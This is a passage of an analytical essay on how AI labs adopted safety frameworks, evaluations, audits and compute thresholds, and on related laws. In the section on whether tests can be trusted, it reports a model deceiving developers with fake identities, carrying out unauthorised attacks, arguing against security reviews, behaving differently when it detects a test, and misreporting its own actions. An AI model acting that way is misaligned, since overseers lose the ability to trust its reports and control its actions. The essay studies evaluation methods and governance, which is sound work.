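For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its rule was to apply ASL-3 safeguards to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

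One of Anthropic's tests was an "uplift trial", which compares how well people do with and without a model. The company hired outside participants and gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The uplift is the average score with Claude divided by the average score without it.

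| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 points | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.53× |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5× or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower limit, and every participant made at least one critical mistake. But the uplift was close to that limit, and Deloitte's experts had separately found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3 and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It left the weaker Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

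Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes what this involved. Separate AI systems called classifiers check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block help with these weapons. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past the classifiers. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights. For instance, two people have to authorise access, and limits on outgoing data make it hard to copy a file as large as the weights unnoticed.

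The trial's results were too uncertain to settle the matter. If both averages were off by the full margin that Anthropic gives, the true uplift could be anywhere from 1.3× (50% against 38%) to 6.3× (76% against 12%), a range that includes both limits. The trial could have reassured Anthropic, but it could not have shown an uplift of 5×, the upper limit, because with the control group scoring 25%, even perfect plans in the other group would produce an uplift of only 4×.

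The decision was still sensible, because Anthropic's rule requires the stricter safeguards unless the company can show that the model is well short of the threshold. An inconclusive result therefore leads to more caution. Few companies had run a test even this good. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers in July 2025, listed one human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the other six.

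### How the idea spread to other labs

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

| | Anthropic (2023) | OpenAI (2023) | Google DeepMind (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Weapons and cyberattacks; autonomous replication | Weapons; cyberattacks; persuasion; autonomy | Biological misuse; cyberattacks; autonomy; AI research |
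| Thresholds | AI Safety Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | Critical Capability Levels |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | No release above "medium"; no further development above "high" | Put development or release on hold, or add further precautions |

OpenAI's framework came from a new team led by Aleksander Madry, a machine-learning professor on leave from MIT with no background in the governance institutes. Google DeepMind's framework had a much closer connection to those institutes. Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, co-wrote the post that introduced it, and Toby Shevlane was on the company's staff.

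Anthropic (2026) counts both frameworks among the successes of its own policy, which it had hoped would start a "race to the top", though it has an obvious interest in that account. Governments were also pushing for such frameworks. By the time METR published its page, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, was already talking about responsible scaling. The British government then asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the government's support.

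The frameworks have since diverged. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, choosing to handle it through its rules for users and for model behaviour. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list that September. Both dangers correspond to an entry in the 2023 paper, which both labs had read, but they came to opposite conclusions about it.

### From promises to law

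At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and the companies chose their own thresholds.

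Anderljung and colleagues had already proposed using the idea in regulation, not just company policy. Their July 2023 proposal for a safety standard would have developers assess which dangerous capabilities a model had or could have, and how controllable it was. Two laws now require something similar.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a safety framework, test for four specified risks (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and send the European Commission a report on each model. They must often also bring in independent evaluators. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, and Markus Anderljung was vice-chair of another.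 Both had co-written the May 2023 paper.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must also report serious incidents to the state. The law sets no thresholds. A company can still write weak rules for itself or change them later, but it must publish and justify important changes. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

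Anthropic now meets these legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, so the company has more freedom to change the commitments that made the policy well known.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Karnofsky, who had helped METR frame the original idea, led the policy rewrite as an Anthropic employee.

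Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists in separate columns what the company will do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. At higher safety levels, the old policy required security strong enough to stop hackers working for a foreign state, but this is now only a recommendation to the industry.

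Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. One executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

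Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead it was in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

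Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work.

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its word, thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth much. Anthropic could reply that the promise had never been absolute. The 2023 version allowed it to loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. METR had recommended an exception of this kind in 2023, provided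 that any company using it openly admitted its work was no longer safe.

But few people read the footnote that contained the exception, and Anthropic did little to correct the impression that the promise was firm. Williams and Freund, who had always thought a pause unlikely, disliked the rewrite at first but changed their minds. They would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it won't follow. That is a fair defence of the 2026 decision, but it is less flattering to the 2023 policy, because Anthropic got credit for a demanding promise for over two years and withdrew it before having to act on it.

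In exchange, the new policy has Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. The reports cover some models that only its own staff use. Anthropic will also publish nonbinding safety goals and grade itself on them. In April, one small revision clarified that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks it should (Anthropic, 2026), and another let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of the Risk Reports.

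### OpenAI holds back a model

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch the following month. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether it stayed within what it was allowed to do, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately.

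Both evaluations measure what a model tends to do, whereas the frameworks of 2023 and 2024 had concentrated on what models can do. The most prominent case of a test stopping a release therefore involved the part of the 2023 proposal that the labs had developed least.

The decision had drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it came a day before the company's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected cynics to call it a publicity stunt but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI kept the underlying model for use in later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

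Jackson approved of the decision but thought OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. Companies earn more if they have the best model on the market, and a rival might be less careful. He also thought OpenAI deserved less trust than before. Its agents had accessed Australian government medical data, and the company apparently took weeks to tell officials.

### The auditors of 2026

Shevlane and colleagues wanted governments to make outside audits mandatory, but the United States has so far accepted a promise from companies instead. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,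 summarized the terms more bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The companies and the administration's AI task force did not agree on deadlines for the accord until December. By the end of 2026, each company is to have an internal team that monitors model safety, an external auditor, and a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. However, Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

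The value of an audit depends on what the auditor can see, who chooses the auditor, and whether a bad report has consequences. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues called the market for outside evaluation under-developed, and in 2026 Anthropic still gave a shortage of established reviewers as a reason for limiting external review. Six large companies looking for auditors at the same time may help create that market, even though their promise is voluntary.

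### Can the tests be trusted?

A test can easily miss an ability that a model has. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3, which had been in use for many months before researchers discovered that it reasoned much better when prompted to work through a problem step by step. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its own evaluations had left out this technique. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it hadn't designed the tests to provide the sixfold margin it had promised. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe.

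Anthropic responded partly by tracking such gaps and partly by relaxing the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six to give its staff time to do them properly. It also acknowledged that it could not confidently predict the margin with its methods. Calculating the margin depended on knowing how far a model was from being dangerous, which nobody could measure, even though the arithmetic had looked precise.

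Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether the labs' tests show that a model could help an amateur develop a bioweapon. Anthropic calls written plans a much weaker guide than real attempts, since an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill. It isn't sure how big an obstacle practical skill is, and some experts told it that people overstate the importance of such skill.

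The biggest worry is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Shevlane and colleagues raised this in 2023 as a reason not to rely only on a model's behaviour. In September 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the released version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments arguing against accurate security reviews. The institute also noted that the model often seemed aware it was in a simulation.

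Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's red team for alignment, said the attacks were concerning even though the model may have thought it was playing a game. His reason was that the model's reasoning was uncertain "and it still attacks, including targets it stated were real".

When a model can tell that it is being tested, this weakens its good results as evidence more than its bad ones. It may have behaved well only because it noticed the test, but if it behaves badly even when it suspects someone is watching, we have little reason to expect better when it thinks it is alone. OpenAI could therefore learn something from GPT-6.1 Astra's poor scores that it could not have learned from good ones. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its 2026 policy. It declines to guarantee that it can keep making a strong case that its models won't engage in sabotage, because AI "may increasingly have the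 ability to detect and manipulate testing".

Finally, the company usually designs the test, runs it, interprets the result and decides what to do. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework" under the new policy, since outside review of its Risk Reports is required only in narrow circumstances. Shevlane and colleagues thought internal tests were irreplaceable, because a lab's own researchers know the model best and have the fullest access to it. But they also wanted outside auditors, and they worried that a company might train a model to pass an audit, much as Volkswagen designed its cars to pass emissions tests.

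### Applying the five tests

AI labs have given more credit for evaluations than for any other idea the researchers proposed. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals in its policy and described the group as the originator of the framework, when it could have claimed credit for being first. However, ARC Evals was a small group of technical testers, and Anthropic did not thank GovAI or FHI.

Some of the wording also matches. Shevlane and colleagues defined an extreme risk partly by "hundreds of billions of dollars" of damage. Four months later, Anthropic used the same figure to define a catastrophe, though it set the number of deaths at thousands rather than the paper's tens of thousands. OpenAI's framework also uses the dollar figure. Jack Clark of Anthropic and two OpenAI employees had coauthored the paper, so the match is probably not a coincidence. Google DeepMind seems to have borrowed from Anthropic.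 It planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training, a schedule with the same unusual structure as Anthropic's.

ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude before the May paper came out, so the paper can't have started the practice. METR published its framework a week after Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic's acknowledgments show that the ideas had reached it earlier. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, and Karnofsky moved to Anthropic after helping with the original framework. The ideas passed among people who already knew one another, some of whom had developed their views inside a lab.

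The rules also have other possible sources. Makers of medicines and aircraft routinely test their products before selling them. Anthropic modeled its levels on biosafety levels, and it also cited proposals from the British, European and American governments. Without METR, the labs would probably still have tested their models and published something about the results. It is harder to see why Anthropic would have promised in advance to stop if the results crossed a certain line, since the promise gave it no commercial advantage beyond a good reputation. That promise, which lasted two years and five months, is the best evidence that the researchers changed what a lab was willing to commit to.

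## Which parts of compute governance did the labs accept?

The leading labs have mostly accepted AI laws that use training compute, measured in operations, to decide which models they cover, as those in the EU, California and New York do. Anthropic wants a stricter threshold. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so a rule that requires testing dangerous models can use it to help identify them before they are built. Labs have also backed limits on selling AI chips to China, with varying enthusiasm. They have told outsiders relatively little about their training runs, and have shown little interest in chips that would let a government check or block their work.

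### Why researchers chose hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest case for governing compute. It started from the three technical ingredients of AI: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost, and it is very hard to stop copies from spreading, whereas a chip is a physical object that somebody has to make, sell and plug in.

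Sastry and colleagues thought compute had four properties that made it useful for governance. It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to deliver chips. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and operations. Finally, a handful of firms dominate its supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones.

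A government could use these properties to see what developers are doing, for instance by having them report large training runs or by keeping an international register of AI chips. It could influence who builds what, perhaps by giving chips to researchers working on beneficial uses. It could also enforce rules through the hardware. Chips might have physical limits on how many can be connected, or a risky training run might go ahead only if several parties approved it.

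Sastry and colleagues offered these measures as illustrations and disagreed among themselves about which were desirable. They wanted to exempt small-scale computing, and they warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy or concentrate power. They also thought compute governance might stop working, either because better algorithms could let developers do more with the same hardware or because a small specialised model could be dangerous without using much compute.

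Five of the 19 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, including Miles Brundage and the lead author, Girish Sastry. Four listed GovAI. Six of the 19 had also co-written *Frontier AI Regulation* the year before.

### From a question to a proposal

Brundage and colleagues had asked in 2018, as a research question, whether computing hardware could be monitored the way inspectors monitor nuclear material and chemical plants to enforce arms treaties. A public database of the world's computing resources might show who could build powerful AI, and would be useful if governments later wanted to limit how people used the hardware. Brundage and colleagues weren't sure whether to count hardware such as video game consoles, and they worried that a public ranking might encourage countries to race for the top.

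Three months later Dario Amodei, who had co-written that report, and Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute* at OpenAI. They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. If it had doubled every two years, the traditional pace of progress in chips, it would have grown only sevenfold. They also showed that outsiders could estimate a model's compute from published details, and that the leading systems used far more than ordinary ones, though they didn't propose any regulation.

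"Toward Trustworthy AI Development: Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims" (2020), whose lead author, Brundage, was by then at OpenAI, recommended that at least one lab measure the compute used in a single project in great detail and report on whether other labs could use the same methods. It also recommended developing security features for AI chips and giving academics more computing power so they could check companies' claims. These measures were meant to let labs prove that they were keeping their promises, which gave labs that wanted to be believed some reason to cooperate.

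In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that an international authority inspect any project above a certain level of capability or compute. They thought tracking compute and energy use could do much to make this workable. Their post came out nine months before the paper by Sastry and colleagues.

### How to count operations

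A common formula gives a rough estimate of the compute needed to train a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction, and about four go into working out how to adjust the model. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues used this formula in OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which found that language models improve predictably as developers add compute. Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic.

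For GPT-3, the calculation is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. The table compares that with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and a hypothetical trillion-parameter model.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (US order, California)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
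| Imaginary model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. It also leaves out the compute developers spend on reinforcement learning after the main training run, on experiments, and on running older models to write training data for new ones, so a law has to specify which of these uses count.

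Runs this large are also hard to hide because they need thousands of chips. Finishing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming they ran at 40% of their maximum speed. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 3,250 in the same time.

### Reporting large training runs

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 introduced the first American reporting rule for training runs. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which at full speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

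No known model at the time had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the order was meant for the next generation of models.

Three months earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had used the same number, 10²⁶ operations, in *Frontier AI Regulation* as an example of a simple threshold above which a model might have dangerous capabilities. Two OpenAI employees helped lead the paper.

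RAND may have been the link between such research and the White House. In December 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order, including its reporting requirements. He cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and an AI researcher who knew about the drafting. One of Open Philanthropy's large grants to RAND came in the same month as the order. This is fairly good evidence that an institute with EA funding influenced the rule, but no public source seems to show who chose the 10²⁶ threshold. That number is the first power of ten above GPT-4's estimated compute, so an official who wanted to cover only future models could have picked it without reading any research.

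The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order behind the rule in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The labs therefore never had to follow a permanent version. In Europe, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ operations.

The leading labs mostly keep their training compute secret from the public. OpenAI had drawn attention to training compute in 2018, but in March 2023 it refused to publish the figure for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Reporting the figure privately to a government is easier for labs to accept because rivals don't see it.

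Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute among different kinds of work. The breakdown appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, and is a better guide to a company's priorities than the size of one training run. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures, with about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

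### Export controls on chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, almost two months before ChatGPT was released. The government was mainly worried about Chinese military power. One link between researchers and the policy was Saif Khan, who wrote reports on the chip supply chain at CSET and later worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. But the field had no settled view on export controls, which a 2019 GovAI paper had called a poor tool for dual-use technology.

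Anthropic became the strongest supporter of chip export controls among the labs. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model in January 2025, Dario Amodei argued that the controls had become more important, though many people concluded that they had failed because DeepSeek had apparently trained the model cheaply. He wrote that when training gets cheaper, companies put the savings into more powerful models, so whoever has the most chips still has an advantage. In April 2025 Anthropic supported the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy American chips. Anthropic also asked for tighter limits on the middle tier.

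OpenAI also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, but it asked the government to let more countries into the rule's top tier. Two months later it announced a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates, which would need American chips. Google, itself a cloud provider, was even less supportive and complained that the rule would place a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

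Each company's position on chips fits its business well. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and doesn't sell chips, so chip controls hurt its rivals and do it little harm. Amodei has consistently warned about the danger of powerful AI in authoritarian hands, so he may well believe it, but Anthropic would have had reason to support the controls even if he didn't. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) lists the controls and transparency laws among the measures Anthropic promoted while stronger ones seemed politically impossible.

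### Checks on chips and in the cloud

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), published shortly before he began working for OpenAI, proposed one of the most detailed methods for verifying what developers do with their chips. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and an inspector could check that the snapshots matched the record. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

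No leading lab appears to have asked for chips that a government could inspect or switch off in this way. OpenAI came closest in May 2024, when it called for chips with built-in security that would keep a model's weights encrypted until they reached an authorised processor. That uses some of the same technology, but to protect OpenAI's property from theft, which a lab has much more reason to want than a chip that protects the public from the lab.

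Cloud companies could do some of the checking instead. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who both worked on the paper with Sastry, proposed in October 2023 that cloud providers identify customers who train very large models, as banks must identify people who open accounts. Microsoft had suggested something similar that May. Biden's order directed the Commerce Department to require American providers to report foreign customers who trained such models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but never finished it under Biden. The rule would have given the government little information about the American labs, because they were domestic customers.

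The newest proposals would check how a company uses all its compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that each AI company keep a database of the chip hours, chip type, and purpose of each workload, and publish the totals. In their example, a company that normally uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable agrees to cut that share to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but they think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

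Anthropic's breakdown of its own compute is a voluntary step in this direction. For now, though, Anthropic does the counting.

### Thresholds in law

Thresholds have made more progress than any other part of compute governance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose that risk, and the Commission can add a model below it.

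California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

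Anthropic supported all three state laws but had doubts about the compute threshold. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called 10²⁶ operations an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. In June 2026 it proposed a federal framework with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). The framework also had financial tests of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research and development spending, as the Chinese news site 新浪科技 (2026) reported in *Anthropic 万字长文*.

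In October someone leaked a draft bill based on this framework. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, saying that the company had turned its ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices. David Sacks, an investor Trump chose as his AI adviser after the 2024 election, objected to the 10²⁵ threshold. He wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

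Sacks's worry is reasonable if meeting the compute test alone is enough to bring a developer under the rules, because chips get cheaper and many small companies will eventually be able to afford 10²⁵ operations. If a developer must also meet a financial test, a startup with little money is exempt however many operations it uses.

### The case against counting operations

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research arm, co-signed *Frontier AI Regulation* in 2023. A year later, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she argued that the thresholds governments had adopted were likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She didn't deny that compute had driven much of AI's progress.

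Hooker's best evidence was that small models kept beating much larger ones from a year or two before. Developers had found better data and better training methods, and had learned to train small models on the outputs of large ones. A model can also become more capable after training if it has more time to reason or can use tools such as a search engine. A count of training operations doesn't measure any of these gains. Hooker thought that if governments used thresholds at all, they should adjust them to current models and combine them with other measures of risk.

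Counting operations is also an inexact way to measure hardware. In a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov distinguishes operations on 16-bit numbers from those on less precise 8-bit numbers. Chips usually do 8-bit operations twice as fast, and Nvidia's Rubin chips do them 4.4 times as fast. A law that counts both kinds the same way treats quite different amounts of hardware as equal.

Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defended thresholds in the GovAI paper *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), agreed that compute is a crude measure of risk. They wanted to use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then determine what safeguards they needed. Compute suits this job because it is easy to measure, outsiders can check it, and a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model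 to test yet.

The defence is a good one as long as the filter errs towards catching harmless models, which wastes some of the developer's time on tests and paperwork. A dangerous model that the filter misses may never be tested. In 2024 the most capable models were also among those that had used the most compute, so Hooker was pointing to a problem that might arise later.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

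The problem had appeared by 4 December 2026, when Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many had taken considerably fewer.

Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. He also thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, according to the Chinese AI news site 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. Compute still mattered a great deal for experiments, reinforcement learning and artificial training data, but the size of a single run no longer showed how capable a model was.

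Anthropic didn't publish figures for individual models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov lowered his guess for the Claude Opus 4 series from about 650 billion active parameters (the ones the model uses for each token) to 450 billion, and from 120 training tokens per parameter to 60. Under the formula above, this lowers the total from 3 × 10²⁶ operations to about 7 × 10²⁵. If the new guess is right, these models fall below California's threshold but well above Europe's.

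SB 53 probably still applies to Anthropic. Nesov thinks its largest models, Mythos and Fable, each took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and one such model is enough to make a company a "frontier developer". But the law's requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model wouldn't cover the smaller Claude models. A rival that kept every training run below that threshold would be entirely exempt, even if its models were as good as Anthropic's. California's technology department must begin annual reviews of the definition by 1 January 2027, so it could recommend a change soon.

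Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would help for a while. Nesov guesses that the training methods introduced in 2026 made compute about three times as effective. If that happened every year, the lower threshold would offset about two years of these gains, and it would also cover more of the smaller companies that Sacks worries about. Anthropic's financial tests are less vulnerable to such gains, because a frontier company still has to spend heavily on research even if no single training run is very large.

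The disclosure also matters for any international agreement to slow AI down, because such agreements usually depend on inspectors finding every computing cluster large enough to be dangerous. The LessWrong user backslashN called the news really bad for these plans, since a small, unmonitored cluster might soon be enough to build dangerous AI. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, someone using the new methods would still need about 10²⁶ to match it, and more to match its successors. Running 10²⁶ operations would take tens of thousands of chips three months, which would be hard to hide. A project that needed a tenth as much compute would be much easier to keep secret.

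OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a different measure two weeks earlier. He proposed that labs set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Labs would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but didn't think loss was a sufficient measure by itself.

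One reason is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Loss is also easy to manipulate. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument, a lab could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss, but would lose business if it made a finished product look less capable.

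Kaplan would combine loss with tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research is done by AI. This is close to Hooker's advice to use several measures, although it would be harder to write into law than a single number. Anthropic has also announced that it will delay the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists the company's voluntary steps alongside his principles for legislation.

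### What the five tests show

The research on compute thresholds came before the laws, so it could have influenced them. Governments adopted the 10²⁶ threshold after Anderljung and colleagues had used it as an example, and the reporting on RAND suggests one way it could have reached the White House. The matching number is weaker evidence of influence than an unusual number would be, because 10²⁶ was an obvious choice after GPT-4.

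The labs were also a source of the idea. Kaplan and McCandlish's scaling laws gave researchers reason to think that compute could predict capability, and Amodei had measured the growth of compute in 2018. Several people who turned these findings into policy proposals worked at OpenAI at the time. Lab scientists had supplied much of the evidence and lab employees wrote much of the policy, so it would be misleading to say that outside researchers persuaded the labs.

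Commercial interest explains the labs' positions on export controls well enough without assuming that research influenced them. It also helps explain why they preferred reporting to government over public reporting, and security features over inspections. It explains their support for compute thresholds less well, since thresholds burden the largest developers and exempt most of their smaller competitors. But a threshold of 10²⁶ operations put little burden on the labs in 2023, when no known model had crossed it.

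Anthropic's request for a threshold of 10²⁵ is harder to attribute to self-interest, because it would bring more of the company's own models under the law, as well as its rivals'. Research may have influenced the request, since Sastry and colleagues had warned in 2024 that better algorithms would weaken compute-based rules. But Anthropic knew how little compute its own models were using, so it could have reached the same conclusion without the research.

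## Why did labs ask to be licensed in 2023, and what became of it?

A compute threshold determines which models a rule covers, but not what the government can do about them. A licensing law could let the government make developers wait for permission. OpenAI asked the US Senate for such a law in May 2023. Two years later its chief executive, Sam Altman, told another Senate committee that requiring government approval would be disastrous. In 2026 the federal government began holding back releases anyway, without the agency Altman had proposed.

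### Altman's request

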